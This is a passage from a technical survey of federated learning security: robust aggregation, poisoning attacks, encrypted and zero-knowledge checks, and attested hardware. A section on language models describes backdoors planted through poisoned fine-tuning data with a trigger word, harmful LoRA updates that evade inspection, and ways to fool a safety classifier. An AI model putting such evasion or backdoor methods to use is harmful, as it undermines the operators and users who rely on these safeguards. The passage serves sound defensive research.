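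The following table uses the conditions that Zhang and colleagues give for each rule.

| Rule | Result in the example | Malicious participants allowed, out of ten | Data the rule was designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to 1 | −0.01 | Four, though each still shifts the average | Similar or differing |
| Coordinate median | 0.1 | Four | Similar |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1 | Four, if the server trims enough | Similar |
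| Krum | 0.1 | Three | Similar |
| FLTrust | 0.1, if the server's own update is positive and of that size | No fixed limit | Similar or differing |
| FLAME | 0.1 plus noise | Four | Similar or differing |

Small federations can tolerate few malicious members. Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with four hospitals it cannot tolerate even one, while the median can tolerate one.

Once malicious participants are the majority, rules that pick the largest or densest group will pick the attackers. According to Wang and colleagues, FLAME's accuracy can then fall to that of random guessing. Their own system groups similar updates and aggregates each group separately, so malicious participants only poison one another and the system doesn't have to decide which group is honest. In their tests, accuracy under general attacks was about 0.8 percentage points lower than in ordinary training without attackers,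 and targeted attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time.

Mistakes in sorting participants into groups can harm privacy as well as accuracy. If an honest hospital is placed in a group of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's total to recover the hospital's update.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

An attacker who knows these rules will avoid sending −10.9. In the attack *A Little Is Enough*, malicious participants estimate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight, and all send $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough for their values to look ordinary.

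Suppose 10 of 50 participants are malicious. To form a majority of 26, the attackers need 16 of the 40 honest values to lie below the value they send. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, 40% of them, or 16, lie below $\mu - 0.25\sigma$. The attackers can therefore send $\mu - 0.25\sigma$, and the median will be close to that value.

Krum can even prefer these updates, because they can look more typical than honest ones. In the model with a million weights, shifting every weight by 0.25 standard deviations puts the malicious update about 1.03 away from an honest one, while two honest updates are 1.41 apart.

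In the Min-Max attack, malicious participants look for the most harmful update whose distance from every honest update is no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates. A single honest participant with an unusual update can raise this limit, allowing all the attackers to submit more harmful updates.

Attackers can do harm without sending anything abnormal. In the Mimic attack, they copy one honest participant's updates. If three of ten hospitals copy hospital 1, its patients count for 40% of the average instead of 10%. Testing each update on its own cannot detect this, but a server that can see the updates could look for duplicates.

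### When honest participants have different data

All of these rules single out participants whose updates differ from the others'. But participants join a federation because they have different data, which leads to different updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that people with different diseases tend to choose different hospitals, and that large hospitals often have more and better data than small ones.

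Suppose three honest hospitals each specialise in a different disease, and their updates for three weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so the model learns a little about each disease. The coordinate median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing. Krum would select one hospital's update and discard the other two, so the model would learn about only one disease in that round.

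A better rule can reduce this problem, but no rule that looks only at the updates can remove it. Suppose nine hospitals send 0.1 for a weight and the tenth sends 2.1. There are two possible explanations:

- The tenth hospital is honest and treats patients with a rare disease. The correct result is the average of all ten, 0.3.
- The tenth hospital is malicious. The correct result is the average of the other nine, 0.1.

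The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to return the same result. It is wrong by 0.2 in the first case if it returns 0.1, and by 0.2 in the second if it returns 0.3. The best compromise is 0.2, which is wrong by 0.1 in either case.

The same argument gives a general lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of participants who might be malicious and $s$ the gap between their values and everyone else's. The two possible correct answers differ by $\delta s$, so any rule must be wrong by at least $\delta s/2$ in one of the cases. If all the participants are honest, the variance of their values is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)s^2$. Substituting this gives

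$$\text{error}^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\delta^2 s^2}{4} \ =\ \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} \ \ge\ \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

In the example, $\delta$ = 0.1 and $s$ = 2, so $\zeta^2$ = 0.36 and the squared error is at least 0.01, which matches the example's error of 0.1 when squared. The bound is zero if nobody can be malicious or if all honest participants send the same values. It does not shrink with more rounds or more patients per hospital, because the specialist hospital's data will still differ from the other hospitals' data.

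The server needs other information to do better. It could test the tenth hospital's update on a trusted set of rare cases. FLTrust's dataset could serve as that set if it includes the rare disease, but otherwise it would favor the majority's updates. Alternatively, the other hospitals could ask the tenth to let an auditor examine its records.

Some defensive aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 1,000 simulated participants who had different data. With no attack, plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%.

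Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when attackers are also present. These are the average accuracies on MNIST across their general-damage attacks, in training where each participant takes one gradient step per round:

| Rule | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Coordinate median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
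| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Differences between participants' data also helped attacks that hide among honest updates. Averaged over all defences, accuracy under *A Little Is Enough* fell from 88.7% with similar data to 31.6% with differing data, and under Min-Max from 87.2% to 27.6%. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. As the formula $\mu - z\sigma$ suggests, malicious updates can move further from the mean when honest updates are more spread out.

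FLTrust's much better result depends on its server having clean data from the same distribution as the participants' data, which a real operator may not be able to get. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences are available when participants' data differs.

### How strong are realistic attackers?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them from Google, argued that laboratory studies greatly exaggerate the threat. Researchers who designed earlier attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, that would mean 250 million phones.

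They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who poison data, and 0.01% for those who poison updates. The lower figure would still mean 100,000 compromised phones. They estimate $25 per phone, so buying the phones would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software working. Someone who controlled that many phones could probably make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud.

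At these levels, even plain averaging reached high accuracy in their tests. On CIFAR-10, poisoned data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and poisoned updates reduced it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, poisoned updates reduced it from 85.4% to 76.4%. (For handwriting, the paper puts the loss from poisoned updates at 10 percentage points in one place and about 2 in another.)

Clipping kept the loss below one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% malicious participants. Rules that needed more computation did no better. In one longer test, 0.1% of participants attacked for 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while the loss with clipping was less than 5%. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute also worked well against poisoned data.

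The argument for clipping is stronger than the argument for plain averaging. Averaging did well partly because the server chose only 25 to 50 participants per round from a much larger population. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server chooses 50 per round, it selects an attacker in about one round in 200. But the Japanese Gboard model described earlier used 6,500 phones per round. At the same rate, about 48% of rounds would include an attacker, and a single update multiplied by $10^{20}$ could destroy an unprotected model.

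The measurements also favour the defender, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that an attacker ruined later would still count as accurate. An operator who saved every version could go back to the best one, but only if they noticed the attack.

For banks and hospitals, they argue that poisoned updates are unlikely because an attacker would have to control a professionally run computer system for a long time, or a member would have to break its contract. They found poisoned data completely ineffective in this setting, even when the updates are simply averaged. However, this conclusion depends on the members being honest and secure. If one of four hospitals poisons its updates, it controls 25% of every round, which is the kind of laboratory condition they criticise. The cost of hacking phones is also a poor guide to the risk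 in public training runs, where strangers join with their own computers and validators check their work.

Their study also covers only general damage. Backdoors need a separate test because a model can keep its accuracy and still contain one.

Some later researchers responded with stronger attacks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because malicious updates pushed in different directions from one round to the next. If an attacker moves a weight by 0.01 per round for 100 rounds, the total change will typically be about 0.1 if the direction is random, but 1 if it stays the same. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the direction consistent. It substantially increased errors without knowledge of the defence or access to honest participants' data or updates. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack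 in which the malicious participants don't need to coordinate with one another.

**Weak tests of defences.** Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that many defences had faced only easy tests. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, they reviewed 50 papers and found that about 30% used only MNIST, a task on which models are naturally hard to damage, and about 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping. Their own experiments set the share of malicious participants at 20% to allow comparison with earlier work. That is 2,000 times the level that Shejwalkar and colleagues had called practical for poisoned updates in an earlier paper, which two of the same researchers worked on.

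In 2026, Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. The server randomly selected ten of 100 participants per round. Between 1% and 10% of participants were malicious, and none could multiply its update to make it stronger. Participants had different data, computing power and connections. The server used plain averaging with no defence.

Selecting participants at random each round makes many published attacks much harder to carry out. Chen and colleagues calculate that if each round selects ten of 100 participants, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious participants in almost every round. They also measured attack success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed a few rounds earlier.

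Under the usual idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, the results varied widely. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records from Texas, the edge-case attack remained effective, but three others were much weaker. On shopping records, the distributed backdoor attack worked well with one share of poisoned data, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which would have exposed the attack. Adding more poisoned data did not always make an attack stronger.

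These results support part of the 2021 argument. Laboratory conditions exaggerate the threat, and an attacker can't rely on an attack working in a real system. But backdoors remained possible with far fewer attackers than most studies assume, at least when the server had no defence. The malicious share was 10 to 100 times the practical limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues gave for poisoned data, so the experiment does not show what an attacker with 0.1% of a billion phones could do.

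Operators have mostly chosen simple aggregation rules. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators, of which only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

### Fine-tuning language models

Attackers can pursue new goals with language models, such as making a chatbot answer dangerous requests. There is less evidence about these attacks than about attacks on image classifiers, and *FedGraph* (October 2026) still calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

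*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Honest participants trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on ordinary conversations, while malicious participants trained theirs on examples of harmful answers. When 20% of participants were malicious, the model's score on a pattern-matching safety test fell from 90.8 to 60.8, and its score from an AI safety judge fell from 75.8 to 20.8. Its general usefulness score did not fall, so an operator who tested only usefulness would have missed the attack.

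Established robust rules did little to prevent this. These are the safety scores with 30% malicious participants, where higher is safer:

| Combining rule | Pattern-matching test | AI safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no malicious participants | 90.8 | 75.8 |
| Averaging | 51.7 | 14.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 11.4 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 18.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 20.6 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow version | 91.9 | 77.1 |

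In Safe-FedLLM, Tao and colleagues use a simple classifier to distinguish harmless from harmful updates, so the defence does not rely on the majority being right. They train the classifier on labelled examples before federated training begins, using only the changes in the adapter's first layer. During federated training, the server gives suspicious participants less weight and skips the round if most participants look suspicious.

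The shadow version scored best in this test, but a determined attacker could evade it. Each participant trains a second adapter that the server uses only for checking, so a malicious participant could train that one on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The other versions inspect the real updates, and they scored 84.4 and 88.9 on the pattern-matching test. An attacker who knows what the classifier detects could still try to design an update that passes.

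LoRA also makes harmful updates harder for the server to detect. An adapter consists of two thin matrices, and only their product changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that two matrices can each look normal even though their product is harmful. A server that inspects the matrices separately will miss this, so it should check the product as well.

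Some backdoors need no malicious participants. Companies often fine-tune language models on conversations from the internet or from crowd workers, and an outsider can plant poisoned examples in this data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated this with ten honest participants and two 7-billion-parameter models. In some tests, the trigger was just the word "Firstly" in a question.

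When 10% of the training examples, spread across all participants, were poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. The poisoned examples make up a small part of each participant's data, but they all push the model in the same direction, so their effects add up in the average.

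In Zhao and colleagues' tests, all the participants were honest, but some had poisoned data. Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had such data. Multi-Krum did worse in Tao and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment otherwise had similar data. Above half, every defence that Zhao and colleagues tested became ineffective, because a rule that follows the majority then follows the poisoned data.

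For this kind of attack, it makes more sense to clean the data before training. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes that participants cooperate to find poisoned examples, since one participant may not have enough data to recognise them alone. Honest participants have good reason to cooperate, but a malicious one can skip the cleaning and train on the poisoned examples anyway. The server would therefore still have to check the updates, which it cannot do in the usual way if secure aggregation hides them.

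## Detecting bad updates without seeing them

Robust aggregation rules measure, compare or sort the participants' updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates from the server. In the earlier example, nine participants sent +0.1 for a weight and an attacker sent −10.9. A server that sees all ten numbers can easily pick out the attacker's, but with secure aggregation it sees only their sum, −10.

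Having the server reject sums that are too large is a weak test. If each update may have a length of up to 1, ten honest participants can produce any sum from −10 to 10, so the attacker's −10 passes.

### Tests that need only the sum

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several defences that work on the aggregate alone. In SparseFed, the server applies only the largest entries of the aggregate. In CRFL, it clips the aggregate and adds noise. Another method trains several global models on random subsets of the participants and lets the models vote on each answer. If an attacker belongs to only one of three subsets, the other two models can outvote the poisoned one.

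The server can also test each new model on clean data and return to the previous version if accuracy falls. But it can't tell which participant was responsible, and this test would miss a backdoor. Most of the rules in the previous section need more information:

| What the test needs | Examples | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| The sum or the new model | Accuracy tests, SparseFed, CRFL | Works unchanged |
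| One update at a time, and perhaps a reference | Length limits, FLTrust's trust score | Each participant can prove that its own update passes |
| Several updates together | Krum, median, trimmed mean, FLAME | Servers must calculate on hidden updates |

### Proving that an update is short enough

In EIFFeL, each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its update passes a public test, such as a limit on length. The other participants check the proof without seeing the update:

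1. The server publishes the test.
2. Each participant secret-shares its update and its proof among the others, and posts the encrypted shares on a public bulletin board.
3. The others check that the shares are consistent. Each then condenses its share of the proof into a short summary.
4. The server combines the summaries, using an error-correcting code to cope with false ones, and publishes a list of rejected participants.
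5. The remaining participants add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the sum.

The proof turns many multiplications into one equation. Suppose the limit on the squared length is 30 and the update is (3, 4). The participant has to show that 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16, which add up to 25, within the limit. The participant finds the polynomial $f(x) = x + 2$, which passes through the update's values, $f(1) = 3$ and $f(2) = 4$. Its square, $h(x) = (x+2)^2$, gives the two products, $h(1) = 9$ and $h(2) = 16$.

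The participant distributes shares of $h$, and only then does the server announce a random number $r$. The others use their shares to test whether $f(r)^2 = h(r)$. If $r$ is 5, both sides are 49. (Comparing 25 with the limit takes further multiplications, which the proof covers in the same way.)

A cheater whose real update is (3, 40) might submit the same $h$. But the others derive $f$ from shares of the real update, so $f(5)$ is 151, and its square is 22,801 instead of 49. A false $h$ of this degree can match $f^2$ for at most two values of $r$, and EIFFeL draws $r$ from about $7 \times 10^{16}$ values. In the team's tests, which involved up to 40,000 multiplications, a false proof would pass about once in a trillion attempts.

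EIFFeL removes bad updates and continues with the rest. An earlier system, RoFL, can only abort the round when it detects one, so one attacker could stop training by submitting an invalid update every round. If the EIFFeL server wrongly rejects a participant, the participant can use the public record to show that its proof was valid, and the others then refuse to finish the round.

These guarantees require fewer than a third of the participants to be malicious. The number of shares needed to reconstruct an update depends on how many malicious participants the operator expects. In the main tests, with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, any eleven could have pooled their shares and read another participant's update.

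With 1,000 numbers per update, a round took 2.4 seconds and each participant transferred 13 MB. With 10,000 numbers, it took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB. The digit-recognition model in these tests had 60,000 weights, but the researchers compressed its updates to 1,000 numbers. Without compression, a round would take about two minutes and each participant would transfer almost 800 MB, if time and data transfer kept growing at the same rate.

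*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reports that EIFFeL requires 15.3 seconds of computation per participant for 1,000 numbers and 152 seconds for 10,000, much slower than the 1.3 and 11 seconds Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured. The paper's own system reduces the work with a probabilistic length check based on randomly sampled vectors.

### A harmful update that passes

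Suppose the model has a third weight that matters only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Nine honest participants send (3, 4, 0), and the attacker sends (3, 4, 2). The squared length of the malicious update is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29, so its proof is valid. Averaging the ten updates moves the third weight by 0.2 per round, or by 10 after 50 rounds if nothing in the honest data pushes it back.

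A tighter limit would slow the attacker, but a limit below 25 would reject every honest update. EIFFeL is guaranteed to accept honest participants only if their updates pass the test. An honest hospital with unusual patients could fail, especially if the clean public dataset the server uses to set the limit includes no such patients.

### Proving the trust score

A participant can also prove the result of a more complicated calculation. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, apply this to FLTrust, in which the server gives each update a trust score based on how closely its direction matches a reference update. Under encryption, the server would need slow homomorphic multiplications to calculate the scores, so in ByzSFL the participants calculate their own:

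1. A key server computes the reference update from a small clean dataset and sends it to everyone.
2. Each participant calculates its trust score, rescales its update to the reference's length and multiplies the two. It encrypts the score and the product.
3. It attaches a proof that it calculated both correctly from the same update and encrypted the right values.
4. A second server checks the proofs, discards the participants whose proofs fail and adds up the other encrypted values.
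5. The key server decrypts the two sums and divides one by the other.

In the earlier FLTrust example, the reference was (1, 0) and the participants' updates were (2, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−50, 0). The participants would encrypt the products (1, 0), (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0), and the scores 1, 0.8 and 0. Dividing the sum of the products by the sum of the scores gives the same result as ordinary FLTrust. The third participant cannot claim a score of 1 because it cannot produce a valid proof for that score.

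The attacker can still choose a different update, and because it receives the reference, it can design that update to score well. If the reference is (3, 4, 0), the malicious update (3, 4, 2) gets a score of 0.93. Fan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary update would point away from the reference and get a very low score, but the attacker doesn't have to choose its update arbitrarily. In ordinary FLTrust, the server doesn't have to show the reference to the participants.

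The two servers must not collude, because one holds the encrypted updates and the other holds the key. The second server could also help a malicious participant by accepting an invalid proof.

The proofs add little time or data. With two participants and 304,000 parameters, a round took about 166 seconds, of which encryption and decryption took 154. Making a proof took 8.4 seconds, and checking both took 0.7. Each proof was 803 bytes, while the encrypted update was 128 MB. In a comparison with 19,000 parameters, ByzSFL took 38 seconds per round, while a version that calculated the scores under fully homomorphic encryption took 3,224.

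### Splitting the check between two servers

Servers can check updates that they hold as secret shares, so participants don't have to verify one another. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers. Each participant sends one share of its update to each server, and the servers jointly calculate the length of every update.

A large update can pass a length limit because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which becomes 0. AlphaFL therefore also limits the size of each entry by having participants submit it as a fixed number of bits.

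The servers set the length limit to the average length of the round's updates, without revealing it. They multiply each update by a hidden 1 if it passes or a hidden 0 if it fails, then add the result to the sum. They learn how many updates passed but not which ones. An attacker therefore can't work out the limit by submitting updates of different lengths and seeing which ones the servers accept.

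But using the average as the limit is risky. Suppose eight honest updates have length 1 and two attackers send updates of length 100 and 10. The average is 11.8, so the servers reject the first attacker's update and accept the second's, unless it exceeds the limit on single entries. The median would be 1. An average also excludes honest participants whose updates are longer than usual. The researchers chose the average even though earlier work had suggested the median, and left finding the best limit to future research.

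To expose a server that alters its shares, AlphaFL attaches a hidden tag to each value, equal to the value times a secret key. If the value is 7 and the key is 5, the tag is 35. A server that adds 2 to its share changes the value to 9, so it also has to add 10 to its share of the tag for the tag to match. It can't calculate that 10 without the key, which the servers hold only as shares.

In the faster version of AlphaFL, every participant knows the key, so any of them could give it to a server, which could then change the result undetected. The slower version keeps the key from participants and withstands a server that colludes with them. If both servers collude, which the security analysis assumes does not happen, they can combine their shares, read every update and forge the tags. With only one dishonest server, the worst remaining attack is to stop the round.

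With 40 participants and 300,000 parameters, the faster version took 21 seconds and generated 9.4 GB of total traffic. The slower version, which adds protection against collusion, took 338 seconds and generated 387 GB, or nearly 10 GB per participant. That much traffic is unrealistic for phones but might be acceptable for a few hospitals.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider two independent servers unrealistic for a company that trains on its own users' data, because another organisation would have to do half the work for a model it may not want. A hospital alliance could more easily find two members willing to run one server each.

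### Comparing encrypted updates

Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which no participant can calculate alone. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, calculate these distances under homomorphic encryption, with help from a trusted key centre:

1. The key centre creates the keys and gives the participants only the public key.
2. The participants encrypt their trained models and send them to the server.
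3. The server calculates the encrypted squared distance between every pair of models.
4. The key centre decrypts the distances, sorts them and selects a model. It returns an encrypted list with a 1 for that model and a 0 for each of the others.
5. The server multiplies each encrypted model by its number on the list and adds the results, without learning which model the key centre selected.
6. The key centre decrypts the result and sends it to the participants.

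For example, five participants might have the values 5, 7, 8, 12 and 40 for a model with one weight. If Krum allows for one attacker, it scores each value by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The value 7 has the lowest score, 1² + 2² = 5, so the key centre returns an encrypted 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The server calculates 0 × 5 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 8 + 0 × 12 + 0 × 40 = 7.

The result is the second participant's model, not mixed with anyone else's. Lancelot encrypts it on the way to the key centre, then sends it to everybody in readable form. The recipients may not know whose model it is, but they can try to reconstruct training data from it without first separating out other participants' contributions. Two early image-reconstruction attacks failed in Lancelot's tests, but this is weak evidence about newer attacks. Multi-Krum reduces the exposure by averaging several models.

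The key centre also learns all the distances. These don't reveal the weights, but they could show which hospitals have similar patients. If the key centre and the server colluded, they could decrypt every model.

Lancelot ran about 21 times as fast as the same calculation in the standard encryption library OpenFHE. For Krum with ten participants and an image model with 21.3 million parameters, each round of training took 548 seconds with Lancelot, 11,560 with OpenFHE and 30 without encryption. Almost all of the improvement over OpenFHE came from graphics cards, which alone reduced the time to 560 seconds. Better cryptography saved another 12 seconds.

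The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of participants, from 45 pairs with ten participants to 4,950 with 100. With 100 participants, a median-based rule took 12.4 hours per round for the same model. At that rate, the researchers' maximum of 200 rounds would take 103 days.

Checking a compressed version of each update can reduce computation and traffic. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) reports 25 to 35 times less computation and 17 times less traffic than the uncompressed version of its method. But compression can hide an attack. If a test checked only the sum of two weights, an attacker could add 50 to one and subtract 50 from the other without changing the sum. The compression therefore has to be hard for attackers to predict.

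### Sorting masked values in the clear

Sorting is especially slow under encryption. In Lancelot, one trusted key centre does it. *PRoVeFL*, published in July 2026, divides the trust among several servers, only one of which has to be honest. Each participant encrypts its update and multiplies it by the same random number, which it receives only in encrypted form. The servers calculate on these masked updates and jointly decrypt only the masked values they need to compare. If the random number is 7, the values 5, 7 and 9 become 35, 49 and 63. Their order is unchanged, so the servers can sort and trim them without further encryption. Krum's squared distances all grow by a factor of 49, which doesn't change their ranking, and FLTrust's cosines stay the same.

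Multiplication also preserves ratios. If a participant revealed that its value was 5 to a server that saw all three masked numbers, the server could divide 35 by 5 to find the multiplier, 7, and then unmask the other two values. The multiplier alone therefore can't protect against a server that colludes with a participant.

PRoVeFL aims to combine privacy, robustness and verifiability. Its checks cover the robust rule as well as the final sum, so an honest server should notice if another server wrongly excludes a hospital. PRoVeFL reports that only three of 16 earlier systems offered all three properties, and that it runs up to 100 times as fast as Prio and ten times as fast as ELSA, two systems that also divide trust among servers.

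### What the checks cost

| System and test | Participants | Numbers per update | Time per round | Who could collude to read an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL, per-update test | 100 | 10,000 | 20.5 seconds | Any eleven participants |
| ByzSFL, FLTrust | 2 | 304,000 | 166 seconds | Both servers |
| AlphaFL, length limit, faster version | 40 | 300,000 | 21 seconds | Both servers |
| AlphaFL, length limit, slower version | 40 | 300,000 | 338 seconds | Both servers |
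| Lancelot, Krum | 10 | 21.3 million | 548 seconds | Server and key centre |

The times are not directly comparable. AlphaFL's times exclude calculations the servers do before the updates arrive, and its tests ran on one machine with a simulated fast network. Lancelot used powerful graphics cards, while ByzSFL ran on an ordinary desktop processor. No test in the table used a model with billions of weights. For language models, encrypted checks would be more practical on small adapters than on whole models.

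### Whether the rule catches the attack

A valid proof shows that a participant or server followed the rule, but only tests with real attacks can show whether the rule protects the model. Many designers of private checks have done few such tests.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most extensive experiments, trying seven attacks, including reversed updates, Min-Max and two backdoors, against four kinds of test. EIFFeL usually protected the model about as well as the same test on visible updates, except on CIFAR-10, where compressing updates from 273,000 numbers to 10,000 reduced accuracy by about 7%. Lancelot's rules worked about as well as their unencrypted versions in tests where 10% of participants had mislabelled data.

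Fan and colleagues measured ByzSFL's speed and traffic but did not test it against attacks. The AlphaFL researchers didn't test AlphaFL's resistance to poisoning either, and relied on earlier studies of length limits. They acknowledge those studies' finding that backdoors for rare inputs can survive length limits for a long time. An attacker can also avoid detection by periodically weakening its updates.

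A private version of a rule also fails wherever the original does. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, Multi-Krum failed to keep the language model safe even though it had access to every update unencrypted. Running it under encryption would hide the updates from the server, but it would select the same updates and produce the same unsafe model.

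## Running aggregation inside attested hardware

Checking encrypted updates is slow because the servers must compute on data they cannot read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can instead decrypt the updates without exposing them to the server's operator, run averaging, Krum or any other aggregation rule on the plaintext, add noise for differential privacy, and release only the result. Participants must trust the chip's manufacturer and need proof of which program is handling their data.

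### How a phone checks a distant computer

Attestation provides that proof. On recent AMD server chips, a TEE protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software a data centre uses to run many virtual machines on one computer. AMD calls this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel's equivalent is TDX. A participant can check such a machine as follows:

1. As the TEE starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement. Changing one character of the program would give a completely different measurement.
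2. The program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and requests a report that includes the public key.
3. The chip adds the measurement and its firmware version to the report, and signs it with a key that no other chip has.
4. The participant checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the measurement and firmware version with the ones it expects.
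5. If everything matches, the participant encrypts its data with the public key, so that only the program in the TEE can decrypt it.

The participant also has to know which measurement to expect. If the server's operator could send each phone a different list of approved measurements, it could send one phone the measurement of a program that copies all the data it receives. Google's system therefore uses a transparency log, a public record of every approved program. Phones won't upload data for a program that isn't in the log. Google also publishes the source code, so outsiders can build the program and check that they get the same measurement. Google could still approve a harmful program, but anyone reading the log could find it.

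Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program protects anyone, so somebody still has to read the program. Daly and colleagues illustrate their interface with a sample program that adds up one number from each participant and then adds a random whole number between −10 and 10. If the participants' numbers were 5, 7 and 1,000, this noise would not hide the 1,000. The sample isn't meant for real data, but a TEE would attest to it just as it would to a program that clips each contribution and adds enough noise.

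### Google's system of September 2026

In Google's new system, phones no longer compute gradients. They upload encrypted training data, and TEEs on Google's servers do all the training.

Each upload carries an access policy, a complete list of the programs that may ever process it. The policy contains the full text of the Python training program and the expected measurements of the software beneath it, from the firmware up. It can also set a maximum privacy budget. Training works like this:

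1. The phone gets a public key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. It checks that the key service's software and the access policy are both in the transparency log.
2. It encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage.
3. When training begins, a TEE called the root asks the key service for the decryption keys. The key service releases them only if the root's attestation matches the policy.
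4. The root runs the Python program. It checks the attestation of other TEEs, called workers, and sends them parts of the calculation over encrypted connections.
5. The program adds noise and releases versions of the model to the operator.

A phone can therefore disconnect after step 2, days before the root and workers start, because it relies on the key service to check them later. The keys expire, after which no TEE should be able to decrypt the data, although Google enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

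The training program can load settings and even a secret function that transforms each user's data while it runs. The privacy guarantee still holds if the function handles each user separately and the public part of the program limits its output and adds noise to it. Auditors can check this without seeing the function.

The system protects what people typed, but Google, which operates it, still receives the noised model in readable form, often many times during training.

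### Rollback and forking

A TEE loses its memory when it stops. Because training takes weeks and machines crash, the TEE has to save its progress outside, in encrypted form. The operator can't read the saved states, but it can keep old ones. In a rollback attack, the operator restarts the program from an earlier state. In a forking attack, it starts two instances of the program from the same state, and each runs as if it were the only one.

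Both attacks can defeat differential privacy. Suppose a TEE adds the values 5, 7 and 9, then adds noise of 3 and releases 24. If the operator can repeat the round a thousand times with fresh noise, the average of the results will be close to the true sum, 21. If the noise is the same every time, the operator could run one copy without participant 3, get 12 + 3 = 15, and subtract this from 24 to find participant 3's value, 9.

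Google's key service keeps a record of each training run to prevent a restarted root from releasing the same model twice with different noise. Whenever the root releases a model, the key service records the matching saved state in the same step. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, a new root can continue from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would then release the round 200 model again.

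The key service runs on a cluster of TEEs that vote on every change to the record. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, argue that clusters of this general kind can't recover securely if most of their machines crash at once. They also need more code inside the TEEs, which means more places for bugs. Takagi and Hasegawa propose using the phones as witnesses instead, in a system where the phones still compute updates:

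1. For each round, the server starts a new TEE and gives it the history of the earlier rounds. Each entry in the history contains a hash of the one before it.
2. The TEE looks up the auditors for this round, a group of phones that the previous round's TEE picked at random.
3. Each auditor checks the TEE's attestation and makes sure that it has not already signed for the same history. It then signs.
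4. Once the TEE has enough signatures, it picks the next auditors, adds up the phones' updates and releases the sum with noise.

To fork the training, the server would need two sets of signatures from the same group of auditors. In one example, up to 10% of all phones are corrupt, another 10% of those available may drop out, and each round has 129 auditors. Suppose 86 of them have to sign. As with the conflicting dropout lists in secure aggregation, only corrupt auditors would sign twice, so the server would need at least 2 × 86 − 129 = 43 corrupt auditors. A round would have only 13 on average. The chance of drawing 43 or more is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ per round, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ over 10,000 rounds, which is within Takagi and Hasegawa's limit of 10⁻⁸.

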